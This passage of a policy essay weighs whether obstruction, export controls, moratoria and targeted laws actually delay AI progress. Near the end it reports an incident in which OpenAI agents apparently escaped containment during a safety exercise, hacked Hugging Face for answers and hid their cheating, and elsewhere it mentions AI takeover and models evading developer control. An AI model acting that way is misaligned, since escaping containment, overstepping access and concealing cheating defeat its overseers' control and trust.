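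Under the formula for lost compute, a developer that is always missing the same share of compute stays behind by the same amount of time, so a gap that stays constant for years doesn't prove that the controls did nothing. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75 percent of the performance of the world's known AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent. If Chinese developers had a fifth as much compute as American ones, and progress depended entirely on compute, they would be almost 18 months behind if compute tripled every year and 12 months behind if it grew fivefold a year. A seven-month gap would mean that they had made up roughly 40 to 60 percent of that delay.

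Besides using efficient methods, developers trailing American companies can catch up by reading published research, hiring people with experience at those companies and training on the answers of American models. OpenAI and Anthropic have both accused Chinese developers of training on their models' answers without permission. Followers can also skip experiments that the leader has already shown to be useless.

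The controls were only partly responsible for China's shortage of compute and for the gap between Chinese and American models. American companies began with more money and more chips, and Chinese models would probably have been behind in 2023 anyway. National totals are also a poor guide to how much compute a single developer has. Even so, Chinese developers would very likely be further along if they had unrestricted access to the best chips. The controls probably delayed them by some months, and the leaks and reversals kept the delay from being longer.

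American developers built the most capable systems throughout this period, so the controls delayed a follower without slowing the frontier. They may have helped the leaders slightly, since chips Nvidia couldn't sell in China were available to other customers, and DeepSeek published many of its methods for anyone to use. Its models were also free to download and cheap to run, which helped AI spread.

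## What a net effect has to count: catch-up, rivals and political reaction

An obstacle can delay AI at first but make no difference a few years later. Developers may make up the lost time once the obstacle goes, or a rival may do the work instead. Opposition can also provoke a reaction from politicians who want AI to move faster. Grace's claim is about the delay that remains after these effects.

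### Catch-up growth

Catch-up growth, or overhang, is faster progress after an obstacle is removed, because unused resources or ideas have built up. Suppose a law bans training any model with more than 100 units of compute for two years. Without the law, the leading developer's compute would have tripled each year, from 100 units to 900. Under the ban, the developer has less reason to buy chips, so its compute only doubles each year and reaches 400. When the ban ends, its compute starts tripling again and reaches 900 in just under nine months. A model that takes 900 units to train therefore arrives about nine months late, although the ban lasted two years.

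Models that were due sooner are delayed longer. A model that needs 300 units would have been possible after a year but has to wait for the ban to end, so it is a year late. One that needs 150 units is almost 20 months late.

For any model due after the ban, the earlier formula for net delay, *D* × (1 − *r*), gives the same nine months. *D* is two years, and *r*, the share of normal growth that continued during the ban, is ln(2)/ln(3), or about 0.63. If the developer had kept tripling its chips, *r* would be 1 and no model due after the ban would be late. Catch-up growth could reverse the delay only if resources built up faster under the ban than without it, and there is no obvious reason they would.

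The AI researcher Nora Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, made this effect one of her main reasons for opposing a pause. She noted that most proposals would stop work on AI models but not on chips, and that the computing power a dollar buys had doubled every two and a half years from 2006 to 2021. At that rate, developers could get 16 times as much compute for their money after a ten-year pause. A shorter pause would have a much weaker effect. Two years of chip improvements would give a developer with a fixed budget about 1.7 times the compute, so the ban in the example above would still delay it by about 18 months.

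Belrose worried more about the jump in compute than about the lost delay. In the example, the developer can use four times as much compute on the day the ban ends, an increase that would normally take 15 months. People would have little time to find and fix problems at each new level of capability. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a similar objection to Grace's essay. He expected better algorithms to accumulate along with compute, which would make it easier for an AI with harmful goals to take over. Both arguments are about danger, and both could be right even if a pause delayed the most capable systems.

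How much developers can accumulate during a delay depends on what the obstacle blocks. Under a ban on large training runs, they can keep buying and installing chips. A data centre moratorium prevents this, so when it ends they may have money and some chips in storage but nowhere to install the chips. The Texas audit falls somewhere in between, because developers could prepare their projects while they waited, and many may get approval at about the same time.

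AI Impacts, Grace's own organisation, looked for catch-up growth in the history of other technologies. *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a search through several hundred graphs, drawn from a database with 135 entries and from 21 case studies. AI Impacts looked for cases where an outside event had interrupted a steady trend and the technology had then rapidly returned to that trend.

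The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when war turned industry to other work, and hardly resumed until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, and in 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record. Speeds then rose very quickly for two years but never quite returned to the old trend. A graph for optical cables looked even more like catch-up growth, but its pause had a technical cause, since the next generation needed three changes at once. The LessWrong discussion of the search produced one more possible case, the American navy between the world wars, but no other great power's navy followed the same pattern.

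AI Impacts suggests several reasons for the shortage of examples. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, and the rules on recombinant DNA are still stricter than they were before the 1974 pause. Investors and students also lose interest in a field that a government has just shut down, and students take longer to come back. Suppliers may slow down too. Record-breaking cars are a negligible part of the market for jet engines, but AI developers are among the main customers for advanced chips, so chipmakers would have less reason to improve them during a long halt.

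This is fair evidence that catch-up growth is uncommon, but it is weaker than it looks because there were few chances to see a recovery. Few technologies have had a clear trend that an outside event stopped and then released. A possible example has since appeared in AI, if OpenAI's sudden pretraining gains in 2026 came from improvements saved up during a two-year stall. AI Impacts would not count this case because the pause had a technical cause, but the case still suggests that stored ideas and spare compute can produce a jump in AI.

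Catch-up growth would therefore probably shorten the delay from a temporary ban but not eliminate it. Grace mentions a similar mechanism in reverse. If the money available for hardware grows by a fixed amount each year, pushing ahead now means slower progress later, and powerful AI arrives at the same time either way. She thought this argument was plausible but possibly wrong.

### Rivals who carry on

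In August 2022 Scott Alexander published an essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, about why people who fear AI rarely try to slow it. In the essay, which also became an episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022), he accepted that burdensome rules can work. He wrote that Europe's ban on GM crops and America's restrictions on nuclear power had effectively stopped those industries. But as Grace summarises his argument, he worried that attempts to slow AI would mostly affect the United States and the most careful companies, so more reckless developers would reach advanced AI first. He asked whether readers would prefer OpenAI to get superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048.

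In Alexander's example, stopping OpenAI delays superintelligence by four years, and stopping Facebook as well delays it by eight. He objects that the delay isn't worth having if the wrong developer wins. That objection is compatible with Grace's claim about speed.

Rivals limit how long the delay can be. If every American developer stopped and Chinese developers kept up their pace, the delay would be seven months, the average gap between them, however long the Americans stopped. It would be longer if Chinese developers need American research and models to keep up. It would be shorter if other governments took the chance to invest more and attract researchers, as Belrose expects, though even she assumes that progress outside the pause would continue at a "somewhat reduced pace".

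Something similar could happen within one country. Shah pointed out that if the public demanded limits on companies that say they are building human-level AI, those limits might bind the companies with safety teams but miss competitors that say they are only making powerful tools. Progress would then depend more on the careless companies, and the delay would last only until they caught up.

Not every domestic rule favours foreign rivals, though. *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that strict limits on large training runs would slow American developers, while requirements to report incidents need not. Limits on publishing research, or on sharing the learned numbers that make up a finished model, would slow foreign developers more than American ones.

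Grace's answer to Alexander is that developers may not be in an arms race at all. In her model of an ordinary arms race, building weapons costs one unit, and a side that builds alone takes ten units from the other. Each side does better by building, whatever the other does. She then supposes that building AI has a 50 percent chance of destroying everything, which costs each side ten units. One side's average payoffs become:

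| | The other side builds | The other side holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Build** | −6 | −1 |
| **Hold back** | −10 | 0 |

Now the best choice is to do whatever the other side does. If both hold back, neither gains by breaking ranks.

With these numbers, the game remains an ordinary arms race until the chance of destruction reaches 45 percent, which is far higher than most estimates. But Grace stresses that she made the numbers up, and extinction is surely much worse than defeat. If destruction counts as a loss of 100 units instead of ten, the game stops being an ordinary arms race at about 8 percent. Grace cites a survey in which the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5 to 10 percent, so it is unclear whether developers are in an ordinary arms race.

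In another of her models, each side divides its effort between safety and speed, and half the benefit of one side's safety work reaches the other. In a case with a 7 percent chance of doom and a rival that spent nothing on safety, the best choice was still to put everything into safety, because making the rival safer was worth more than a chance of beating it.

These models show that a race isn't inevitable, but people act on the risks they perceive. A government that thinks AI is safe will keep building it regardless of the true risk. Residents who object to a data centre's noise give foreign governments no reason to think AI is more dangerous, so crude opposition can slow one country without making its rivals more cautious.

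Alexander later became much less worried about how safety rules would affect the race with China. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025) estimates that the main safety bills would add about 1 percent to the cost of training a model, and that the demands likely to follow might add another 1 percent. He thought the United States had ten times as much compute as China, so these costs would reduce its advantage only to about 9.8 times. Assuming compute triples every year, developers would lose three to seven days if the extra cost reduced their compute by 1 or 2 percent.

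In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, he also questions how much winning matters, comparing AI with electricity, which made Thomas Edison rich but didn't give America lasting power over other countries. The comparison works only if AI turns out to be about as important as electricity, and many people who worry about a race expect AI to be far more important.

### Large firms and small ones

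A rule with a fixed cost is much harder on small companies than on large ones. Alexander estimated that a leading developer might spend $25 million on the safety tests in recent bills, a thousandth of the cost of a $25 billion training run. People at AI companies told him the true burden, including delay and complexity, would be nearer a hundredth. Those bills apply to the largest developers, but a less targeted law that imposed the same $25 million cost on a start-up that had raised $50 million would use up half of what it had raised.

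Alexander was more concerned about laws such as Colorado's 2024 act, which would have made schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI for decisions assess it for discrimination every year. He thought some of them might never adopt AI, some start-ups might fail early, and in some markets one big company with a good legal team might become the only supplier that customers dared to use. Evidence from medical devices and GM crops supports this view, since small or inexperienced organisations also coped worst with strict rules there.

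It is less clear whether concentration slows the frontier, and it could even speed it up. Suppose three developers have 100,000 chips each, and one gives up because of new rules. If the other two split its chips, each has 150,000, which puts them more than four months ahead of schedule at the usual rate of growth. The most capable system depends on what a single developer can do, so a rule that reduces the number of developers could lead to that system being built sooner.

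But fewer developers also means less competition and fewer independent attempts to find better methods. The start-ups that a broad law discourages are often customers of the frontier developers, which would have less to spend on chips without their payments. Frey and colleagues' study of Europe's privacy law suggests that greater concentration didn't make up for the loss of innovation there. A few companies already controlled frontier AI before most of these rules existed. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) repeats The Economist's summary that "Five men control AI." Driving out small firms would probably have little effect on the frontier in either direction, and more effect on how AI spreads.

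### The political response

AI's supporters have responded to the opposition partly with money. Leading the Future, a political committee that backs candidates who favour AI, started with $140 million. Brookings reports that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, each gave $50 million. Ordinary employees of AI companies set up a rival group, the Guardrails Alliance, which collects small donations and wants stronger oversight.

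The committee's $140 million is trivial for the industry. Schneier and Sanders (Nathan Sanders, not the senator) put American spending on data centre infrastructure at about three-quarters of a trillion dollars for the year in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026), and $140 million is about 0.02 percent of that. It would be an excellent investment if it prevented even one serious restriction. Masley, however, thinks AI companies spend little on resisting the data centre backlash compared with their revenue, and takes this as a sign that they aren't very worried.

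Companies can also go to court. Officials in Saline Township, Michigan, which has about 3,000 residents, rejected a data centre for OpenAI and Oracle. The developers sued, the township settled, and the project went ahead. Schneier and Sanders think opponents mostly defeat early, speculative proposals, while well-funded projects near construction can usually overcome opposition.

The federal government could remove many obstacles at once by overriding state laws. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed suspending state laws on AI development for three years. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), their bill would also add to the largest developers' duties by requiring audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. House Democrats rejected it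 within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

State AI laws were still in place at the end of 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the privacy group EPIC had since December 2025 opposed every federal move to override them. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the Democrats' midterm victory, though the result could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight.

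Data centres have produced a separate political response. *How AI Data Centers Are Shaping Politics* (Tran, 2026) describes growing pressure on both parties to act, and a deal between President Trump and major technology companies. Schneier and Sanders report that the Trump administration has also signalled it would open federal land to AI infrastructure and override state objections to it.

A response like this is the most plausible way for crude opposition to speed AI up. By SemiAnalysis's count, local moratoria had delayed progress by roughly nine days. Suppose the government responded by easing permits enough that compute grew by a factor of 3.05 each year instead of 3. Developers would gain about five and a half days a year, and after two years they would be further ahead than if there had been no opposition.

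There is no good evidence that this has happened. It is also hard to tell how much of the federal help is a reaction to opponents, because the administration wanted to build AI quickly anyway. So far the political response seems more likely to weaken obstacles than to add extra speed. The conflict has also helped opponents, because politicians saw that data centre restrictions were popular and began to propose more of them.

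### Attention spent on buildings

Masley worries that data centre fights will use up the political effort that AI regulation needs. He asks voters to imagine one candidate who wants strict rules against catastrophic AI risks and another who wants to ban data centres, and he expects the second to look tougher on AI companies. After a moratorium passes, voters may think that politicians have already dealt with AI and that further rules for the most powerful models are unnecessary.

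Masley also points to a poll in which few people gave anything like AI safety as their reason for opposing data centres. In his experience, people who think every question to a chatbot wastes a shocking amount of water or energy often conclude that AI is useless, and then find it harder to believe that it could become dangerously capable. If opposition pushes computing into smaller buildings or other countries, governments will find it harder to know who is training what. He is unsure about all of this, and says he could be badly wrong if the backlash leads to a national moratorium combined with strict export controls.

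Schneier and Sanders share Masley's concern about distraction but disagree about what is important. They think AI companies may be glad to fight over buildings while trying to capture the value of whole industries, including law, medicine and teaching. They want states to regulate AI, governments to tax AI computing, and the public to have AI systems that it controls. They regard much of the campaign debate about AI safety as marketing by rival companies, so they would see some of the attention Masley wants for catastrophic risks as another distraction.

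David Karpf's *Data Center Activism as a Strategic Lever for AI Backlash* is more hopeful about the same fights. He wouldn't put data centres' energy use among his ten greatest worries about AI, and he calls the local campaigns "an imperfect vessel" for the wider backlash. But he thinks they can work indirectly, like a bank shot in billiards. A county that refuses a contract might force companies and politicians to reconsider how AI develops.

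Cambridge, Massachusetts, offers some support for Karpf, since its moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments led to a fairly careful safety law. But that happened because residents studied the subject first, and a county that has just blocked a data centre has no particular reason to study AI models. New York passed the RAISE Act, a safety law for the largest AI developers, before it ordered its data centre moratorium. This shows that a state can do both, but not whether the moratorium will make the next safety law harder to pass.

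If Masley is right, most of the loss is in safety rather than time. Alexander estimates that the safety bills that data centre fights might crowd out would delay frontier AI by three to seven days, less than the estimated effect of the local moratoria. A legislature that chose a moratorium over a safety law could therefore slow AI slightly more but leave it more dangerous.

### What a short delay is worth

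A delay that survives every offset may still be too short to matter, though Grace gives several reasons to value a short one. If huge efforts gained only a year or two, researchers would have that much longer to work on safety, and governments would have longer to prepare. Relations between countries change often enough that an agreement that is impossible now might be possible by then. Public opinion can also change quickly, as it did when COVID-19 spread in February 2020, so during one extra year people might come to support several more. She also notes that a year's delay gives the world eight billion extra person-years, of which only a tiny part has to be useful.

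The same calculation gives almost 200 million person-years for a nine-day delay, but that number is misleading because most people would spend the time as they always do. If 1,000 people work on making AI safe, nine days gives them about 25 person-years in total. That is worth having, but it is little to gain from more than 300 local moratoria.

Extra time is also less useful if the obstacle slows safety work too. One objection in the discussion of the LessWrong post *We can prevent progress* is that government red tape might slow safety research even more than AI in general. Belrose makes a related argument about pauses. She thinks safety researchers learn most by testing their ideas on the strongest models, and that they achieved little before 2020, when they had nothing like a general AI system to study. Grace acknowledges that safety research may be more effective later, in which case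 it would be better to wait and slow AI when it is closer to being dangerous.

Catch-up growth also affects how people can use the added time. In the example of the two-year ban, the 900-unit model arrives after 33 months instead of 24, so researchers gain nine months in total. They get two full years with models of up to 100 units, but they lose the 15 months in which they would have watched AI improve from 100 to 400 units, because developers can build a 400-unit model as soon as the ban ends. *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* favors slower progress for this kind of reason, so that people can understand the most powerful systems before stronger ones replace them. Permit fights and lawsuits are more likely to slow AI progress than to halt it, so crude opposition may provide more useful time than a formal pause would, although it has caused very little delay so far.

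## What a targeted intervention has to do differently

Grace grants that speeding up one particular thing might require understanding it. Slowing one thing without slowing the work around it should require understanding too. For example, anyone can stop a broken hospital lift by cutting power to the whole building, but stopping it while keeping the operating theatre running requires knowing the wiring.

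Differential slowing means delaying one activity more than another. Grace's suggestions include some of this, such as moving investment from projects that produce large but poorly understood capabilities to projects that help people understand them. She also suggests agreeing on precautions for well-defined future situations, as biologists did at Asilomar. Both ideas depend on someone being able to tell the two kinds of project apart.

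### Two activities that share the same compute

Suppose a company has 100 units of compute a month. It spends 90 on capability work, which will produce a dangerous model after 1,800 units. It spends the other 10 on safety research, which will produce a way to control that model after 240 units. The model arrives after 20 months and the control method after 24, so for four months the company has a model it can't control.

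| What happens to the company | Dangerous model | Control method | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 months | 24 months | Model, by 4 months |
| All work stops for six months | 26 months | 30 months | Model, by 4 months |
| Both activities lose half their compute | 40 months | 48 months | Model, by 8 months |
| Only capability work loses half its compute | 40 months | 24 months | Method, by 16 months |
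| Ten units move from capability work to safety | 22.5 months | 12 months | Method, by 10.5 months |

Halving all the compute delays the dangerous model by 20 months, which people outside the company could use to prepare. But it also doubles the time the company spends with a model it can't control. Moving a tenth of the compute delays the dangerous model by only two and a half months, but the control method is ready before the model is. Someone who cared only about slowing AI would prefer the halving, which causes eight times as much delay.

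The example assumes that both activities need compute equally. If safety research mostly needs researchers' time, halving the compute would leave the control method at 24 months, and a blunt obstacle would happen to reverse the order. If safety research needs access to the newest models, as Belrose thinks, it can't get so far ahead of capability work, and the last two rows are too optimistic.

A poorly targeted obstacle can also hold back the use of AI more than its development. If limits on data centres mostly restrict use, as Masley expects, the models will keep improving while the public has less first-hand experience of what they can do. He calls this a bad trade for safety.

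### What the measure has to specify

To get the result in the last two rows, an official has to tell the two activities apart from outside the company and affect only one of them. A measure that does this needs:

1. A named harm, because otherwise nobody can say which activity to slow.
2. An observable sign of that harm, such as a number of chips or a test score, since an inspector can't observe an accident that hasn't happened.
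3. Coverage of everyone who could cause the harm.
4. A way to update the sign as the technology changes.
5. Enforcement that costs a developer more than it would gain by ignoring the rule.
6. Protection for useful work that shows the same sign.
7. A condition for lifting the measure.

A rule that binds only some developers can do more damage than one that fails everywhere. A commenter on *Slowing down AI progress is an underexplored alignment strategy* points out that responsible developers are the most likely to comply, so a rule may slow them most. The commenter adds that safety research probably becomes more productive as AI approaches human level. Rules in the leading country would then use up some of the leaders' most valuable research time before a rival catches up. For example, if a developer is seven months ahead of its foreign rivals and a domestic rule delays it by three months,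 its lead shrinks to four.

Useful work is hard to protect because safety and capability research overlap. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. Researchers developed this technique partly to make AI safer, and OpenAI later used it to turn a language model into ChatGPT. A 2017 exemption for safety research would have protected one of the techniques that made AI a mass product.

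Proposals to restrict AI differ in how the restriction would end. The moratorium in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would last until Congress passes a law that protects the public from the dangers of AI, and people will disagree about which law does that. A draft of the bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes a separate call, backed by Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, for a ban on superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely. This condition is tied to the danger but is hard to measure. LegisTrack, a website that summarises bills, describes a Senate proposal for a federal programme to test advanced AI, which would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. A fixed date is easy to check, but the danger may pass sooner or last longer.

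### Counting training operations

The best-known observable sign is the amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, which 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could perform in about a month. A developer can estimate the amount of computation before training starts, but can test for dangerous abilities only once there is a model to test.

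The threshold has become less selective as compute has grown. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was probably the first model above it. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. The Act gives their developers extra duties but doesn't ban the models. Officials will have to divide their attention among many more of them, including some far behind the frontier.

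The threshold also misses capable models. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) notes that DeepSeek reported 2.788 million chip-hours of pretraining for V3, which works out to roughly 3 × 10^24 operations. V3 came close to the American frontier with only about a third of the compute that triggers the presumption.

The EU can't decide whether to raise or lower its compute threshold without saying which harm the threshold is for. A threshold meant to cover only the leading models has to rise tenfold about every 17 months if the largest training runs grow fivefold a year. One meant to cover any model with a particular dangerous ability has to fall, because better methods keep reducing the compute required. That compute halves every six to eight months, so the threshold should fall tenfold about every two years.

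Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the frontier and covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. They expected it to capture 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, a manageable number. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is still dangerous after a larger training run moves the threshold past it. A moving threshold suits harms that only the most capable systems can cause, or harms against which defences improve quickly.

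The Act has provisions for some of these problems. The European Commission can change the threshold, and it can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk based on factors such as its abilities or number of users. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it poses no such risk. The Act also permits fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue. Prabhakar and colleagues caution that the system depends on coordination between European and national authorities, adequate staff, and technical standards that are still incomplete.

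The Act doesn't apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market or into service. This protects useful experiments that may never lead to a product, but it could also exempt an American company that uses a dangerous model in its own laboratories, perhaps to automate AI research, without offering it to Europeans.

### Reporting laws in California and New York

California's SB 53 defines the harm much more precisely. It concerns a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion of damage, in one of a few listed ways. These include a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later stages such as reinforcement learning. Its strictest requirements apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500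 million. From 2027, a state agency must review these definitions every year and recommend changes to the legislature.

SB 53 also covers the internal use that the European law can miss. Large developers must summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

This law is well targeted by most of the requirements above, but hardly anything in it would slow a developer down. A company has to publish a safety plan and follow it, but the company decides what the plan requires. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any developer large enough to have the heaviest duties.

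New York's legislature went further in June 2025 when it passed the RAISE Act. That version would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it exempted universities doing academic research. Governor Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing changes that removed the ban on release and brought the Act close to California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and a repeated violation can cost them $3 million. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

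The negotiators kept the reporting duties and removed the part most likely to delay a dangerous model. Reports can still be useful, because regulators who later want to restrict a particular ability will need to know which models have it. But neither state has a rule requiring a halt after a bad report.

### A ban on "precursors"

Senator Sanders told the Associated Press, "It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down,'" when discussing the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The bill he proposed with Representative Greg Casar attempts something harder than saying so. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment.

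*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence in two ways. One is a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The other is a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. The second definition describes a harm fairly clearly, but a system could meet the first and still be safe.

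Waiting for either kind of system to appear would be too late, so the bill also covers "precursor" characteristics, which are any that "could lead to" superintelligence, as quoted in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The bill lists six and would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that has even one. The first is the ability to automate AI research and development or greatly accelerate it.

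Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that the bill would outlaw the leading models already in use. Its best evidence is the sponsors' own statement, in a press release, that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. The bill's list also includes this kind of hacking. Reason also cites a November 2026 estimate by METR that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as in an earlier period, mostly because the company used AI in its research. It is debatable whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the bill doesn't require great acceleration if the system automates the work.

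The charge is probably right that the bill's wording covers today's AI, but that isn't necessarily a mistake. When Sanders announced the bill, he referred to an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise. They hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment and tried to hide their cheating, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). A legislator who thinks such systems are already too dangerous would want a ban to include them.

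The list is more open to criticism for also covering systems with beneficial uses. A system that automates AI research can also automate safety research, and a security company may need a model that can break into computers to find weaknesses before criminals do. Because the bill covers possession, a person who downloaded a capable model to study it might be breaking the law.

The penalties make the vague wording matter more. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty". According to Reason, the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. Developers who risk prison and can't tell what the ban covers will also avoid work it doesn't cover.

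If Congress passed the bill, it would slow American frontier development far more than any measure now in force. It would also direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls, which at least addresses the problem of foreign rivals. But Cappelletti reported that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. By November, Casar was talking about a "skinny bill" limited to recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI. A narrower bill would need to define that term, which the existing bill uses once and never defines, according to Reason.

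### Removing one ability

The sponsors' summary also describes a more selective approach, in which the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to carry out unauthorised cyberattacks. A developer could try this by leaving material on cyberattacks out of a model's training data. Suppose its previous model scored 30 percent on a hacking test, and its new one would score 90 percent with the material and 80 percent without it.

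With the removal, the score would rise by 50 points from one model to the next instead of 60, so the developer would give up a sixth of the gain. If the score had been rising steadily, this would delay hacking ability by one month for every six months between the models. The failure rate on the test would be 20 percent instead of 10, which would matter more to an attacker who needs many steps in a row to succeed.

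If the model did almost as well as before on everything else, this would be close to what differential slowing should look like, with one ability held back and the others mostly unaffected.

It would be hard to make a model much worse at hacking alone, because hacking depends heavily on ordinary programming skill. A developer can delete instructions for attacks, but a model that understands software well can work out many of them. Removing more of what makes it good at hacking would also make it worse at writing and repairing programs.

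A voluntary removal also applies only to the developer that chooses it, and no one enforces it, so rivals can keep the same material in their training data. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up), someone with enough compute and expertise could train the model on the missing material and recover some of the lost ability.

### The case for blunt rules

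These difficulties with targeting are reasons to consider a blunter measure, since regulators may aim at the wrong thing. Suppose four lines of research might produce a dangerous system, and an official has a 40 percent chance of picking the right one. A precise rule that delays the chosen line by a year gains 4.8 months on average. A blunt rule that delays all four by five months gains slightly more and doesn't depend on the guess, but it also delays everything else it covers by five months.

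When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, he objected that it covered only the largest models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. SB 53, which he signed a year later, has the same weakness.

Narrow rules are also easier to evade. Nvidia designed the H800 to fit just under the first American limits on chip exports, and many French companies stayed just below 50 employees to avoid the rules that apply at that size. An AI developer could similarly stop training at 9 × 10^25 operations to stay under California's threshold. Developers can't evade a general shortage of chips or electricity this way. A limit on the size of training runs might even speed up the search for better algorithms, because researchers would have fewer other ways to make progress.

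A blunt measure can unite people who would not agree on a precise one. Axios notes that Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, have both opposed data centres. They would probably find it harder to agree on which abilities make a model dangerous. The hundreds of local moratoria show how quickly a simple demand can spread.

In Congress, however, a broad measure may attract less support than a narrow one. Casar thought his pared-down bill might win over some Republicans, and the AI safety laws that California and New York passed are narrow. Breadth seems to help when people with different complaints can all support the same local ban, but less so when a legislator has to answer to companies and voters who depend on the technology.

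Some technology enthusiasts think precise restrictions are politically impossible. They argue that a campaign for one careful exception will end up slowing progress everywhere, while established companies shape the rules to suit themselves. The Sanders and Casar bill gives them some support, since it starts with superintelligence but extends to systems already on sale. A targeted proposal can also fail by losing its force, as in New York, where a bill that could have stopped a dangerous release became a reporting law.

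A temporary blunt measure could give legislators time to write a precise one, as Cambridge's moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments did. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill follows this pattern. It would succeed only if the new department could write workable rules while its staff were still learning about the systems, and if developers didn't build up so many chips and ideas during the pause that the rules were out of date when it ended.

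### The cost of being precise

A LessWrong commenter saw a tension between two arguments in Grace's essay. Grace argues that obstruction doesn't need discernment, but she also rejects the charge of Luddism by comparing dangerous AI to radioactive toothpaste, which people can refuse without opposing technology in general. The commenter replied that slowing a broad area means giving up good technologies along with the bad, which makes it more Luddite than Grace admits. The commenter added that it does more harm and gives people fairer reasons to oppose it.

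The commenter still thought that broad slowing might be worth these costs if it reduced the risk of extinction. The objection therefore leaves Grace's claim about speed intact, but it weakens the toothpaste comparison. Banning one brand of toothpaste is a choice between technologies, but closing the chemical industry to get rid of that brand would also stop the production of medicines, and patients' complaints about that couldn't be dismissed as a misunderstanding.

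According to the same commenter, being more selective has a different drawback. A campaign that identifies the most dangerous research ends up "painting a big target" on it, and ambitious researchers may find that research exciting. The commenter thought this had already happened with human-level AI, because early warnings about it also drew attention to how powerful it could be.

Secrecy is one possible answer. Grace describes how the physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues tried to keep nuclear research from helping Germany in the 1940s. Scientists could send a paper to a journal to establish that they had made a discovery first, and ask it to delay publication. But secrecy can itself reveal information. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing work on nuclear fission. He concluded that the research had become a military secret and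 wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project.

A public warning about the main lines of AI research now reveals little. The leading companies are openly trying to automate their own research, so a bill that names this as a precursor doesn't give them the idea. A warning is riskier if it describes an obscure method few people have noticed, or lists in detail the attack techniques a developer removed from its training data.

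The commenter suggested a way to criticise research without revealing which ideas are promising. When a prominent researcher proposes a route to human-level AI, a critic can explain what would go wrong if it worked, without saying whether it would. Regulators can similarly restrict what a finished model may do without naming the methods that produce those abilities. They would then depend on tests of finished models, and would have to act after a developer had built a dangerous system but before anyone misused it or it escaped control.
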